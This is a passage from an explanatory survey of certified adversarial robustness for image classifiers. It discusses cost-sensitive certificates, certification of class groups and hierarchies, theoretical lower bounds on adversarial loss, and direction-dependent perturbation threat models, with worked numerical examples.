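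In a comparison at σ = 0.25 and length 0.25, Margin-CS certified 93.5% of cats against "dog", with an overall accuracy of 80.9%. The method of Zhang and Evans certified 92.4%, but its overall accuracy was 61.2%. Xin and colleagues could also apply Margin-CS to the full ImageNet, where they report gains of about 15 to 20% for classes such as street signs and traffic lights.

They also tested skin lesion images, with a missed malignant lesion costing ten times as much as a false alarm. Margin-CS certified 34.4% of the malignant lesions, compared with 21.1% for the best method that ignored costs, and both had an overall accuracy of about 83%. With two classes, the only wrong label is always the runner-up, so the costly radius equals the standard one and the gain must come from training. Even on unattacked images, the network detected only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, far too few for clinical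 use.

### Certificates for groups of similar classes

A cost matrix with zeros inside each group and ones elsewhere defines a simple class hierarchy. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) directly certify robustness with respect to such groups. Their "affinity robustness" requires that the network's top few classes stay the same under every allowed perturbation and all belong to one permitted group, such as one of CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses.

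The proof uses a limit on how fast the difference between two scores can change as the picture changes. In the earlier example, the scores were 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck. If no allowed perturbation can change any difference by more than 1.5, "dog" might overtake "cat", because they are only 1 apart, but "truck" cannot overtake either, because it is 3 below "cat" and 2 below "dog". The top two therefore remain cat and dog. If these form a permitted group, the picture has a certificate. Otherwise the network returns no answer.

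This check does not need the true label, so it also works on new pictures after deployment. Leino and Fredrikson report that relaxing the requirement this way led to fewer rejected pictures and higher certified accuracy on suitable datasets. The guarantee is certain, unlike that of a noisy vote, but their limit on the scores can be loose, and the network then rejects more pictures than necessary.

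Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, certify a more general label when the specific one is uncertain. They label each pixel of a street scene by taking votes over noisy copies of the image. If the votes for a pixel switch between "car" and "truck", they certify it as "vehicle" instead of giving no answer. They use one set of noisy copies to choose how general the label should be and a fresh set to test it, because using the same votes for both would invalidate the statistics.

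Combining votes can greatly increase the certified radius. In the cat example, "carnivore" would get 98% of the votes and have a certified radius of 1.03, compared with 0.14 for "cat" against "dog". The combined label is less specific, so Anani and colleagues give less credit for general labels.

### The best any classifier could do

A certificate describes one classifier, but other proofs give a limit that no classifier can beat. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) study how low any classifier could bring the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation, which is the quantity that adversarial training minimizes. Earlier bounds of this kind covered only the 0–1 loss, which counts every error equally.

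If an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same picture, any classifier must give both the same answer. If the two original pictures are equally common, the average 0–1 loss is at least 0.5 and the average cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The general calculation considers every set of pictures from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same picture. Considering only sets that span two or three classes takes less computation and still gives a valid, though possibly weaker, lower bound on the loss.

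García Trillos and García Trillos's first theorem appears to cover losses defined by a cost matrix, though they do not work out such a case. The theorem requires only that the loss for each true class be a convex function of the probabilities, along with some technical conditions. The expected cost, which is WPGD's sum W with p = 1, is linear in those probabilities and therefore convex. The costs need not be symmetric. Their second theorem, which describes the problem from the attacker's side, does not apply because it assumes that the loss depends only on the probability of the true class.

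With such costs, the unavoidable loss depends on which classes overlap. Suppose the cost of confusing a cat with a dog is 0.2 and the cost of confusing a cat with a truck is 1. If an attacker can turn a cat image and a dog image into the same image, the lowest possible average cost over the two is 0.1. For a cat and a truck, it is 0.5. For a malignant and a benign lesion, suppose the cost is 10 for missing the malignant one and 1 for calling the benign one malignant. The best answer is then always "malignant", with an average cost of 0.5, compared with 5 for always answering "benign".

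These limits probably do not explain the weaknesses of current classifiers. As Terzi and colleagues noted, standard perturbations are much smaller than the distance between any two pictures in the usual datasets, so the bound for such costs would be zero on those pictures. García Trillos and García Trillos computed their bound for 60 invented points in a plane and for 200 MNIST digits, and the unavoidable loss grew with the size of the allowed perturbations. There is no equivalent calculation for animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

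### Changing which perturbations count

The standard caps treat all perturbations of the same size alike, even if one adds harmless blur and another turns the object into something else. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, the 2025 conference version of the preprint on perturbation "threats" mentioned earlier, propose a cap that depends on direction. For each picture x, they take 50 representative training pictures from every other class and treat the direction towards each as unsafe. The projected-displacement threat of a perturbation δ is

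threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of max(δ · u, 0) / (½ · distance from x to the other picture)

If a cat picture and a truck picture are 20 units apart, moving one 5 units straight towards the other gives a threat of 5/10, or 0.5. Moving it 5 units at right angles to every unsafe direction gives a threat of 0. Strong noise or blur can therefore have a low threat even though it changes many pixels a lot.

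The basic version uses class labels but no hierarchy. An optional version, PD-W, multiplies the denominator by the WordNet distance between the two classes, which ranges from 0 to 1. If cats are 0.2 from dogs and 1 from trucks, moving a cat picture towards a dog counts five times as much as moving it equally far towards a truck at the same pixel distance. A cap on this threat excludes most movement towards dogs, so a classifier has to stay stable mainly when pictures move towards distant classes.

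But neither version weights the classifier's errors. A perturbation within the cap that makes the network label a cat "dog" counts as much as one that makes it label the cat "truck". The projected-displacement threat therefore complements a cost matrix, and a tester could use both.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested six robust ImageNet classifiers and found almost no difference in robust accuracy between the basic threat and PD-W. The best classifier scored 32% with the basic threat and 31% with PD-W. They suggest that the networks cannot tell distant classes apart. A weak attack is another possible explanation. PD-W allows only a subset of the perturbations that the basic threat allows, so robust accuracy should never be lower under PD-W, yet it was one point lower for three of the six networks. The results are not certificates, because they come from running AutoAttack with the ordinary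 cap and then shrinking the perturbations to fit the new one. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for the new threat often give lower accuracy.

### Size, accuracy and the choice of costs

Certificates for costly pairs cover only small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans cap the change to each colour value at 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. A certificate for Euclidean length 0.5 covers every perturbation that changes no colour value by more than about 2.3/255, assuming values from 0 to 1. Xin and colleagues' gains shrink as perturbations get larger, and all the methods they tested fail beyond a length of about 1.5.

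*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that smoothing usually needs networks trained on noisy pictures, which takes more computation and reduces accuracy. The smoothed CIFAR-10 networks above classify about 67% of unperturbed pictures correctly, while Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95.2% in 2017. Stronger protection for costly labels lowers accuracy further. When Xin and colleagues doubled the weight of their robustness terms from 3 to 6, the share of cats with a certificate against all other classes rose from 51% to 81%, but overall accuracy fell from 67% to 58%.

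The cost matrices are mostly invented for the experiments. Zhang and Evans say that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious costs tied to a real security problem, and Xin and colleagues chose classes that ordinary networks often get wrong. Neither used taxonomic distances as costs, although both methods would accept them. If distance is a poor measure of harm, a certificate based on it would guarantee protection against the wrong mistakes. It would also take much more computation than certifying a short list of dangerous pairs, because in the worst case the computation for certification by smoothing grows with the square of the number of classes.
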